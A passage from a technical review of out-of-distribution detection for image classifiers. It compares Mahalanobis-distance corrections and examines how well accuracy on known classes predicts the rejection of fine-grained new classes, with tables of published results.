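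The distance computed on only the first 9 principal components detected house numbers with an AUROC of 88.09%. The other 503 components gave 94.05%, slightly more than the 93.92% of the full distance. But a classifier that used only the later components labelled 20.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% for one that used the first 9. The full distance was therefore detecting house numbers mostly by features that hardly matter for classification.

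Kamoi and Kobayashi then ignored the class labels and measured the distance to the global mean, which is the $D_0^2$ that relative distance subtracts. On house numbers, this marginal distance did as well as the original, scoring 93.92%. Ren and colleagues tested it on new classes that resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the new one, it scored 52.88%, barely better than guessing.

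These results are compatible if far images differ from known images along directions in which known images hardly vary, while near images mostly don't. A photographed house number can have colours and edges unlike those of any training image, and dividing by a small variance magnifies the difference. A CIFAR-10 cat is an ordinary small photograph of an animal, so for that image those directions add only noise. Correcting the distance for near classes can therefore make it worse for far ones. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports such a case. On a ConvNeXtV2-B network, relative distance lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 30.3% to 28.1% but raised it on textures from 30.4% to 33.2%.

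The top directions are also not always the useful ones, even in ImageNet networks. Janiak and colleagues computed FPR95 using only the top directions and using only the bottom ones. Some networks needed just a few of the top directions, while others needed most of them. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best with mainly low-variance directions. As with the oracle, the useful directions depend on the test set, so a rule such as "keep the top 120" is unlikely to transfer to other networks or test sets.

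### Normalizing the features: Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein's correction addresses a different fault in the sum. The single covariance matrix fits poorly if some classes have much longer feature vectors than others, because longer vectors usually also scatter more widely.

Suppose one known class has feature vectors about 10 units long with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and another has vectors 30 units long with a standard deviation of 3. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A new image that lies 3 units from the first class's mean in some direction is 3 of that class's standard deviations away. But that direction adds only 9/5 = 1.8 to its squared Mahalanobis distance, the same as for an average image of the second class. If every feature vector is first divided by its length, both classes have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the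 new image's term becomes 0.3²/0.1² = 9, compared with an average of 1 for images of the known classes.

Mahalanobis++ consists of this division. It normalizes the training features before computing the class means and covariance, and normalizes each test image's features the same way. It doesn't change the network, whereas Haas and colleagues' method normalizes features during training.

Müller and Hein found the predicted fault in a SwinV2-B transformer. Feature vectors varied far more in length, both between and within classes, than the fitted Gaussians implied. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were known or new, so the detector accepted them. Lengthening the new images' feature vectors improved detection, and shortening them worsened it. This dependence on length also explains why plain Mahalanobis distance can miss a completely black image, which activates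 few features. On a CLIP-based transformer, the plain detector failed 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, while the detector with length-normalized features failed none.

The table gives the FPR95 on the two near test sets for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Test set | Plain | Relative | Normalized | Normalized and relative | Best other score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
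| ConvNeXtV2-B | NINCO | 30.3% | 28.1% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| SwinV2-B | NINCO | 58.2% | 48.2% | 31.3% | 34.4% | 32.6% |
| DeiT3-B | NINCO | 52.5% | 47.4% | 38.8% | 38.3% | 45.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | SSB-hard | 53.8% | 54.6% | 46.9% | 51.6% | 45.9% |
| SwinV2-B | SSB-hard | 81.4% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 47.8% |
| DeiT3-B | SSB-hard | 72.8% | 69.8% | 62.8% | 61.6% | 61.5% |

Normalization helps in every row. On SSB-hard, however, the best-performing score for each network used the logits or probabilities, and on SwinV2-B the energy score beat normalized distance by 14 points. The corrected distance therefore still misses some useful information in the classifier's outputs.

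Over 44 ImageNet networks, normalization lowered the FPR95 on NINCO by an average of 10.9 points. Müller and Hein's averages also imply that relative distance alone lowered it by 4.6 points and the two corrections together by 10.6. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the corrections probably fix some of the same errors. Whether adding relative distance to normalization helps depends on the network. It lowered the FPR95 by a further 0.6 to 4.0 points on the seven ConvNeXt and DeiT3 networks trained without the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

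Normalization worsened the average FPR95 over five test sets for three of the 44 networks. Two are vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularization, and their feature lengths already varied about as much as expected under a Gaussian. The third is a ResNet-50, whose average rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. But when Kim and Yoon tested a ResNet-50 with different trained weights, normalization lowered its average from 83.9% to 45.1%, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether to normalize.

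Janiak and colleagues make the strength of the normalization adjustable by replacing $h$ with $h/\|h\|^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. They choose $\beta$ using only known features, based on how many directions these vary in locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. On the twelve ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 over near and far sets was 37.2% without normalization, 36.0% with $\beta=1$ and 35.3% with the chosen values. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and test sets, but tuning it improved the average only slightly.

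### Adding the spread of the distances: MahaVar

Known images typically have one short distance to a class mean and many long ones. Kim and Yoon's detector, MahaVar, uses this pattern by adding the variance of the distances to the normalized score, so that a higher total means a more familiar image:

$$S(x)=-\min_c D_c^2(x)+\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\big[D_c^2(x)\big]$$

where the variance is over the known classes and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

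Neural collapse gives a value for this variance in the ideal case. If an image lies exactly at its class mean, and the means are all a distance $K$ apart, its squared distances are one 0 and $C-1$ copies of $K^2$. Their variance is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. Kim and Yoon's theorem relaxes this to allow each known image to be up to $\varepsilon$ from its class mean, with $\varepsilon<K/2$. The variance is then still at least

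$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sqrt{\frac{2C}{C-1}}\right)^2$$

The theorem uses ordinary squared distances, but Kim and Yoon state that a similar bound holds for Mahalanobis distances. The theorem also assumes that the class means form the full symmetric arrangement, which is impossible for a thousand classes with ViT-B's 768 features. The variance term did help less on ViT-B, raising AUROC by 0.3 points over five test sets, compared with 1.2 on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B.

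A second theorem says when new images have a lower variance than known ones. It requires centred feature vectors of length one. If $R\le 1$ is the length of the class means, the angle $\theta$ between the new image and every class mean must satisfy

$$|\cos\theta|<\frac{R-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{C-1}}$$

To meet this condition, even with no scatter, the new image would have to be more than 70° from each of ten class means, or more than 88° from each of a thousand. A new class that resembles a known one won't meet it. Kim and Yoon show that under this condition the distance to the nearest class already ranks the images correctly, so the guarantee covers cases in which the detector doesn't need the variance.

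Their other result is more relevant to near classes. Under the same symmetric geometry, the variance equals $4R^2\rho/(C-1)$, where $\rho$ is the share of an image's squared feature length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. $\rho$ is essentially the square of NECO's share. The variance can therefore help detect a new image that is as close to a class mean as a known image, if a larger share of the new image's squared feature length lies outside the subspace. It can't detect the lookalike in the three-feature network, whose share inside the subspace is slightly above the average for known images.

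The variance term lowered the FPR95 by about three percentage points on both SSB-hard and NINCO, averaged over the three networks. But on the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the FPR95 on house numbers from 60.15% to 83.94%. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation images from outside the known classes (Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones), so the detector still relies on some assumptions about what new images look like.

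Most of the improvement over plain distance comes from normalization, and hardly any from scaling by the covariance. In Kim and Yoon's comparison of distance measures, Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean got an AUROC of 71.40% on SSB-hard, compared with 71.50% for Mahalanobis++. One reason may be that they add 0.001 to every variance. Feature vectors of length one have a total variance of at most 1, so with ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the average variance is below 0.0005. The added constant is larger than that, so it must even out most of the differences between directions.

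### Changing the features or the stored training set

Irrelevant features add noise to nearest-neighbour distance too. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) addresses this during training. To compute each class's logit for an image, the network multiplies the features by the class's weights and adds up only the largest products, for example the top quarter. The detector then uses ordinary nearest-neighbour distance on the trained network's features.

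With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this subspace method lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 58.34% to 50.10% and raised AUROC from 87.90% to 89.80%. The energy score on a normally trained network had almost the same FPR95, 50.64%, and an AUROC of 88.66%. The subspace method requires training a new network, though training took slightly less time than usual.

Ghosal and colleagues support the method with a bound on how well nearest-neighbour distances can estimate the density of known features. The error grows with the number of dimensions $m$, on the order of

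$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

for $N$ training images and the $k$-th neighbour. With 50,000 images and $k=20$, the first term is 0.46 for 10 dimensions, 0.91 for 86 and 0.98 for 342. Going from the DenseNet's 342 features to a quarter of them therefore hardly changes the bound, so it doesn't explain the measured gain.

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the stored training features instead of the network. A few training images have extreme values on some features, and a new image that lies near one of them can look familiar. For each feature, the method computes how far the training values are from their average, sets a limit at a high percentile of these deviations, and moves any value beyond the limit back to it. It doesn't change the test image's features.

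Clipping lowered the FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points for the nearest-neighbour detector, and from 12.19% to 8.72% for NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the energy score. Liu and colleagues call iNaturalist a near set, but the current OpenOOD benchmark counts it as far, and they didn't test on SSB-hard, NINCO or CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In their supporting simulation, they also assume that features of new classes are more spread out than those of known classes, which may not be true of new classes that resemble known ones. We therefore have little reason yet to expect clipping to help with near classes.

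Another approach adjusts the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that, with a ResNet-18, this raised Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC on near sets from 68.78% to 79.83% and lowered FPR95 from 73.30% to 62.48%. The baseline was weak, as it was in the genomics task, and the corrected detector still accepts most images from new classes at the FPR95 threshold.

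### How much near-class error remains

Kim and Yoon compare the plain distance with two of the corrections on the same networks. The table shows FPR95 on four near test sets. The ImageNet columns are averages over ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B, and the CIFAR columns are for ResNet-18.

| Score | ImageNet, SSB-hard new | ImageNet, NINCO new | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 new | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
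| MSP | 83.2% | 73.6% | 61.9% | 80.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.0% | 73.8% | 64.4% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 78.5% | 62.0% | 57.3% | 82.1% |
| MahaVar | 75.9% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 82.3% |

The corrections clearly improve on the plain distance, but the best of them still accepts more than half of the new images in every column. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, neither corrected score matches MSP. Both also fall short of MSP on SSB-hard with the ResNet-50, where normalization raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 47.3% to 66.3% and the variance term raised it to 68.7%, compared with 72.2% for MSP.

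Better networks reduce the error much more. The lowest FPR95 on NINCO among Müller and Hein's 44 networks was 18.4%, for Mahalanobis++ on ConvNeXtV2-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 34.6% on the same network, so the correction helped even there. On SSB-hard, ConvNeXtV2-B reached 46.9% with Mahalanobis++. This may be close to the limit, since contamination could leave even a perfect detector with an FPR95 of about 40%.

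## Predicting fine-grained rejection from accuracy on known classes

The choice of network can affect near-class detection more than any correction to the score, so it would be useful to identify good networks before collecting images of new classes. The obvious predictor to try is closed-set accuracy, the accuracy on test images of the known classes, because it is reported for almost every published classifier. Vaze and colleagues found that it correlates closely with how well a network detects new classes, but later work has shown that this holds in considerably fewer cases.

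### The correlation between accuracy and AUROC

Vaze and colleagues began with the small benchmarks that open-set researchers usually use, such as one with 20 known and 180 new classes from Tiny ImageNet. They trained a small convolutional network with three methods. The first was ordinary training, with MSP as the score. The second, ARPL, learns a point for each known class that represents everything outside that class, and treats an image as familiar if it lies far from at least one of these points. The third adds artificial confusing examples to ARPL's training. They ran each method on five choices of known classes per dataset. Across all methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

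Part of this correlation probably reflects differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easier both to classify and to reject than Tiny ImageNet images. Accuracy and AUROC would therefore correlate across datasets even if improving a classifier on any one dataset did not improve detection.

The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because the known and new classes stay the same and only the network changes. Across several architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for the Hard new classes (SSB-hard) and 0.63 for the Easy ones. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in size, it was 0.99 for Hard and 1.00 for Easy. A vision transformer didn't follow the trend, possibly because its pretraining on ImageNet-21K had included the new classes.

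### Does calibration explain the correlation?

Vaze and colleagues justify the correlation with an argument about calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all images to which it gives a confidence of $p$, it labels a share $p$ correctly:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With unlimited data, a classifier that minimizes cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated. A classifier with lower test error is presumably closer to that minimum, and so better calibrated. Its low confidence is a more reliable sign of a wrong label. Any known label is wrong for an image of a new class, so the better classifier should give such images low confidence.

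The last step doesn't follow, because the probability in the definition covers only images of known classes. Suppose a classifier of beagles, poodles and Dalmatians gives 1,000 known images a confidence of 0.99 and labels 990 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated on these images. If it also gives 200 foxhounds a confidence of 0.99, its calibration on known classes is unchanged, but only 990 of the 1,200 labels, or 82.5%, are now correct.

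A calibrated classifier can even be required to assign high confidence to the wrong class. If an image of a foxhound produces the same features as a group of known images, 99% of which are beagles, the classifier must label the foxhound a beagle with a confidence of 0.99. Better training on the three known breeds might raise that confidence to 0.999.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence informative. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of three equally common breeds a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting any new class is 50%.

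#### Longer features for known classes

Another explanation, which Vaze and colleagues give in an appendix, concerns the length of the feature vectors. Without biases, the cross-entropy loss for an image of class $c$ is

$$L=-w_c\cdot h+\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}$$

A longer feature vector lowers the loss for an image that the network classifies correctly. If the image is difficult, a long vector that points partly towards the wrong class produces a high loss, so training keeps the vector shorter. New images may resemble difficult ones, and their vectors may also stay short. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known and new images started at similar lengths, but those of the known classes then grew substantially more.

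This explains why a better-trained network could separate known and new images more widely, and why the maximum logit, which grows with feature length, could detect the difference. But it applies only to new images that are difficult for the network. A viceroy butterfly that the network confidently labels as a monarch is not difficult, so its features can be as long as a monarch's.

### Better training of the baseline

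If accuracy and detection improve together, ordinary advances in image classification should also help detection. Vaze and colleagues tested this by improving the training of their small network step by step. The table shows results on Tiny ImageNet with the maximum logit as the score. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3% | 69.6% |
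| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger augmentation (RandAugment) | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, gradual warm-up | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Across all the variants tested, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93, but the gain in AUROC per point of accuracy varied greatly. Training for 200 epochs with a better schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC. Its effect on detection must therefore come largely from something other than accuracy.

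The results also showed that researchers had been comparing new methods with a poorly trained baseline. Published papers reported an AUROC of 57.7% for MSP on Tiny ImageNet, using networks trained for only 30 epochs. Training for 100 epochs raised it to 68.9%. Over six benchmarks, the improved baseline beat the published one by an average of 15.6 points. Better training contributed about 14 of those points, and the maximum logit less than 2. When ARPL with confusing examples was given the same training, its average AUROC differed from the baseline's by 0.03 points.

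### The gap that remains on birds and aircraft

The Semantic Shift Benchmark tests whether this also holds for fine-grained classes, and grades its new classes by their similarity to the known ones. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each fine-grained dataset, starting from a network pretrained on photographs of places rather than on ImageNet, which contains some of the held-out classes. Using the maximum logit as the score, they got an AUROC on birds of 88.3% for the Easy new species and 79.3% for the Hard ones. On aircraft, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%.

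The bird classifier labels 86.2% of known birds correctly. That accuracy is the same whether the new species are Easy or Hard, so it cannot explain the nine-point gap between them. A better classifier might still narrow the gap, and we can estimate by how much from the published figures.

Let $a$ be the accuracy. AUROC is an average over known images, so it splits into a part for the correctly classified ones and a part for the rest:

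$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC for separating new images from correctly classified known images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC for separating new images from misclassified known images. Open-set papers often report OSCR (open-set classification rate), the area under a curve that plots the share of known images that are both accepted and correctly labelled against the share of new images accepted. This area equals the first term, $a\,A_{\text{correct}}$, so dividing OSCR by accuracy gives $A_{\text{correct}}$.

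For birds, OSCR was 79.8% on the Easy species and 73.1% on the Hard ones. Dividing by the known-class accuracy of 86.2% gives $A_{\text{correct}}$ values of 92.6% and 84.8%. If the classifier labeled every known bird correctly, and the newly correct images scored like those it already labeled correctly, AUROC on the Hard species would rise from 79.3% to only 84.8%. The gap between Easy and Hard would shrink from 9.0 points to 7.8.

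The same figures give an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of about 45% on the Hard species, so misclassified known birds tend to score as less familiar than new ones. Fixing those errors helps detection, which is one reason accuracy and AUROC rise together. But most of the gap comes from Hard new species that score like correctly classified known ones. A new species may differ from its closest relative in a trait, such as foot colour, that the network doesn't need to tell the known birds apart, so accuracy on those birds doesn't test for it.

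### Training methods that raise accuracy and harm detection

Two popular augmentations can raise accuracy while making detection worse. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another, and MixUp blends two whole images. Both mix the labels in proportion. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (Jia, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested them on Tiny ImageNet with seven networks. Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every case. The table shows CutMix on five of the networks.

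| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | AUROC, ordinary | Accuracy, CutMix | AUROC, CutMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 80.9% | 80.8% | 84.3% | 75.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.2% | 81.3% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.3% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 86.7% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 82.6% |

With ordinary training, the seven networks rank in the same order by accuracy as by AUROC, even though they come from three architecture families. Accuracy predicts AUROC poorly when the comparison spans both training methods. A VGG-16 trained with CutMix has the same accuracy as a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, 84.28%, but its AUROC is almost eight points lower.

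The explanation in terms of feature length fits this result. For an image that mixes classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the loss becomes

$$L=-\lambda\,w_{c_1}\cdot h-(1-\lambda)\,w_{c_2}\cdot h+\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}$$

The network no longer benefits from pushing the features as far as possible towards a single class. Jia and colleagues found that networks trained with CutMix had shorter feature vectors and smaller logits, and that both differed less between known and new images. Augmentations that alter one image at a time, such as covering part of it, raised both accuracy and AUROC slightly.

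They also trained networks to imitate a second network that had learned without mixed images. Combining this with CutMix raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 88.0% and its AUROC to 84.1%. The VGG-16's AUROC rose only to 78.2%, below the 80.8% it reached with ordinary training.

#### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) made a much larger comparison in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and ran 21 detectors on each. The eight test sets included SSB-hard and NINCO, as well as images much less like the training classes, such as textures and handwritten digits.

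Among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the rest, the correlation was −0.082, and over all the networks it was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but a correlation of −0.082 is so weak that accuracy is almost useless for predicting AUROC in that range. The rise comes mostly from networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a classifier), which make up most of the low-accuracy group. This training lowers accuracy and compresses the logits.

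As accuracy approaches the baseline, detection improves steeply for the MSP score but only modestly for nearest-neighbour distance. Splitting the AUROC by whether the known image is correctly classified suggests why. The table gives averages over all the networks and kinds of test set.

| Score | Correctly classified known images against new | Misclassified known images against new |
| --- | --- | --- |
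| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

If both values stayed fixed, four more points of accuracy would raise AUROC by 0.9 points for MSP, by 0.2 for nearest-neighbour distance and not at all for GRAM. Much of the benefit of accuracy is therefore specific to scores that treat a likely misclassification as a sign of a new class, and feature-geometry detectors benefit less.

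Above the baseline, detection clearly worsened for some scores designed around the activations of ordinary ResNets, but barely worsened for GRAM. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularization, including MixUp and CutMix, compresses the features and narrows the range of maximum logits. This agrees with the Tiny ImageNet results.

The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, and the kind of test set explained 34%. Leaving out SSB-hard and NINCO raised the pairing's share to 33%, because all the detectors had performed poorly on those two sets. Choosing a compatible training method and detector therefore seems to matter less for near classes than for far ones. None of the test sets consists only of close relatives of known classes, so the study can't show whether accuracy predicts fine-grained detection any better.

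### Confident mistakes with stronger networks

A detector can have a high AUROC and still make many confident errors. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) measures these errors separately, as the share of images the detector accepts among new-class images that the classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9. With MSP on DINOv2 features, the detector accepted 16.3% of all images of new bird classes but 44.2% of the confident ones. Such errors matter where people review only the cases the system is uncertain about.

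Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger networks can make the problem worse. On aircraft, they replaced a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 and kept MSP as the score. The share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. But among new aircraft with confident predictions, the share it accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. With the energy score, this second share rose from 92.8% to 98.2%.

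However, the comparison doesn't hold the rejection of known images constant. The ResNet-50 system rejected or mislabelled nine out of ten known aircraft, and a system that accepts very little will also accept few new images. The networks also differ in which images they are confident about. Suppose a weak network is confident about 100 new images and accepts 48 of them, while a stronger one is confident about 50 and accepts 43. The stronger network accepts a higher share of these images (86% rather than 48%) but makes fewer confident errors. The result shows that better features don't remove confident mistakes, but not that a stronger network makes more of them at the same threshold for known images.

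The measure is also biased against MSP in the same way as ImageNet-O, because it selects the test images by their high softmax confidence.

A high softmax probability means that one known class fits much better than the others, but that class may still fit poorly. The proposed detector therefore checks directly how well the predicted class fits. It measures how close the image is to training images of that class, how much closer it is to them than to images of other classes, how many of its nearest neighbours have the predicted label, and how much closer it is to that class's mean than to any other class's mean. Good results on the other checks cannot offset a failure on one. The detector then combines the result with the residual.

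At the same rate of rejecting known images, this accepted 19.8% of the new birds that were classified with high confidence, compared with 33.8% for the residual alone. On aircraft, both accepted about 7%. But at these thresholds the detector also rejected 41% of known birds and 70% of known aircraft, which is too many for most applications.

### Discouraging features that relatives share

Higher accuracy on known classes may not help a network reject a new species if the network relies on features that the whole genus shares. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* tries to change those features. It uses iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, with 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species as the known classes. It grades new species by their distance from the known ones in the biological classification. A species one step away shares a genus with a known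 species, while those seven steps away are plants and fungi. All networks are ResNet-50s trained from scratch, so pretraining can't have included the new species.

Detection was hardest for new species in a known genus. With the maximum logit, AUROC was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. When both scores used an ensemble of five networks on birds, the nearest-neighbour score had a lower AUROC (64.1%) than the maximum logit (70.1%).

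Networks trained to recognize species detected new classes better than networks trained on genera, families or orders, even when the new birds came from an unfamiliar family. The species-trained networks also classified the broader groups more accurately. This fits the idea that each distinction a network has to make among known classes preserves information that a detector can use.

The proposed method, hierarchy-adversarial training, goes further by penalizing features that reveal the broader groups:

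1. Attach one linear classifier for species to the network's features, and one more for each broader level, such as genus and family.
2. Train each of these classifiers to predict its own level as well as possible.
3. When passing the gradients back into the main network, keep the sign of the species gradient and reverse the others.

The main network then minimizes

$$L=L_{\text{species}}-\lambda\sum_{t\ge 1}L_t$$

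where $L_t$ is the classification loss at broader level $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It has to identify the species while making the genus and family hard to read from the features. Features that close relatives share become less useful, so a new species should activate fewer of its relative's features. The distances between class averages changed as intended, with new species moving away from known species in the same genus.

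The table gives averages over five networks for new species in a known genus. The "supportive" version adds the broader losses instead of subtracting them.

| Training | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Insects, accuracy | Insects, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species labels only | 67.4% | 68.0% | 82.9% | 75.3% |
| Supportive | 66.6% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 67.6% | 69.9% | 82.7% | 76.6% |

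The adversarial version improves AUROC by one to two points at almost the same accuracy. But the supportive version, which encourages the features that the method is supposed to remove, gives much the same gain, so the theory behind the method explains at most part of the improvement. The adversarial version's advantage is clearer with the nearest-neighbour score and ensembles, where AUROC on birds was 64.1% for ordinary training, 65.6% for supportive and 67.8% for adversarial. However, it is worse at detecting more distant new classes.

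These experiments also show that detection does not always follow accuracy. As the adversarial penalty increased, accuracy fell, while AUROC on new birds rose up to a certain penalty strength and then fell.

### Fine-grained results from 2026

Current methods have improved fine-grained detection, but they help most with new classes that are less similar to the training classes. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested several training methods on the bird, aircraft and car sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The best method, SpHOR, first pulls each image's length-normalized features towards a direction for its class, then trains a linear classifier on the resulting features.

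SmoothOperator adjusts the amount of label smoothing for each training image. If $u$ is the highest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the correct one, the amount is

$$\varepsilon(u)=\frac{2\varepsilon_0}{1+e^{\alpha u}}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the usual amount and $\alpha>0$ sets how strongly it varies. With $\varepsilon_0=0.3$ and $\alpha=3$, an image with a clear lead of 0.9 gets 0.56, and one that narrowly favours a wrong class, with $u=0.2$, gets 0.21. Less smoothing pulls the ambiguous image more strongly towards its class.

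The table shows AUROC for ResNet-50 networks, averaged over three training runs.

| Training and score | Birds, Easy | Birds, Hard | Aircraft, Easy | Aircraft, Hard | Cars, Easy | Cars, Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 73.2% | 68.4% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| SpHOR, MSP | 80.8% | 72.2% | 84.4% | 78.0% | 90.3% | 81.4% |
| SpHOR + SmoothOperator, MSP | 81.8% | 72.6% | 84.6% | 77.9% | 90.9% | 81.6% |
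| SpHOR + SmoothOperator, maximum logit | 83.0% | 71.5% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| SpHOR + SmoothOperator, PostMax | 83.2% | 71.7% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 90.8% | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from SpHOR. SmoothOperator adds at most about one point, and the differences it makes on the Hard sets are within or close to the variation between runs. Together they raise MSP by 8.6 points on the Easy birds but by 4.2 on the Hard ones. Which score works best also depends on how closely the new classes resemble the training classes. The maximum logit and PostMax do better than MSP on the Easy birds and aircraft but worse on the Hard ones, so the maximum logit's advantage in the earlier small benchmarks doesn't extend to the most similar classes here.

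The bird and aircraft figures are lower than those Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. The newer study used images 224 pixels wide instead of 448, which hides small details, and its best bird classifier is 77.3% accurate instead of 86.2%.

Accuracy only partly predicts how the training methods rank by AUROC. On birds, the four methods that Bahavan and colleagues tried to improve rank in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC with MSP. On aircraft, a version of SpHOR without MixUp is 2.3 points more accurate than ordinary contrastive training, but its AUROC on the Easy classes is 4.8 points lower.

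Adding MixUp to SpHOR raises accuracy and AUROC on all three datasets, the opposite of its effect in the Tiny ImageNet experiments. The difference may be because SpHOR normalizes the features while training on mixed images, then trains the final classifier on unmixed ones. The Tiny ImageNet results therefore don't rule out MixUp in general, and anyone choosing a training method would need to test MixUp together with the rest of the method.

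In *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection*, Li, Huang and Guan (2026) try to remove information that doesn't help identify the class. Their network reduces differences in style, such as colour and lighting. It also learns to reconstruct the part of the image that it uses for classification while making the background hard to reconstruct. They held out classes from four datasets without selecting them for similarity to the training classes, so their results are not comparable with those on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table shows FPR95 on the held-out classes. MixOE trains on additional web images mixed with known ones.

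| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 78.6% | 43.9% | 67.2% | 77.6% |
| ViM | 92.7% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 91.1% |
| Dual Feature Decoupling, MSP | 75.3% | 45.8% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| MixOE | 70.6% | 31.1% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| Dual Feature Decoupling with MixOE | 69.4% | 29.7% | 58.5% | 69.2% |

Without extra images, the method improved detection on aircraft and birds and slightly harmed it on cars and butterflies. When the new images came from the other datasets instead of held-out bird species, it lowered FPR95 from 31.3% to 18.6%, compared with a gain of three points on the held-out species. A simpler version of the network, with only two kinds of normalization, did as well as the full version on held-out birds.

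An easy test can be very misleading for a feature-geometry detector such as ViM. On the aircraft network, ViM detected every image from the other three datasets at the usual threshold, but only 7.3% of the images of held-out aircraft.

These results also show that accuracy on known classes can't be used to compare rejection across tasks. The MSP classifiers for aircraft and cars have similar accuracies, 89.6% and 91.8%, but the aircraft detector accepts 78.6% of images from new classes and the car detector accepts 43.9%.

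### Using accuracy to choose a network

Accuracy is a reasonable way to choose among sizes of one network family if the training method, pretraining data, image resolution and score are the same. Improving a poorly trained classifier is also worth trying before a more complicated detector. For MSP in particular, fewer mistakes on known images should mean fewer known images that look new.

Accuracy should at most be used to shortlist classifiers trained with different methods. A classifier that gained a point of accuracy from CutMix, or from a regularizer with a similar effect, may have become worse at detecting new classes. One can choose from the shortlist by holding out several classes that closely resemble others in the training set, retraining each candidate without them, and comparing FPR95 separately for each held-out class. All candidates need the same held-out classes and pretraining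 rules.

If retraining every candidate is impractical, published OSCR and accuracy figures can still help. Dividing OSCR by accuracy shows how well a score separates images of new classes from the known-class images that the classifier labels correctly. When that value is low on the Hard classes, as with the 84.8% for birds, improving accuracy alone will leave many images of similar new classes undetected.

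## Separating changed appearance from new classes

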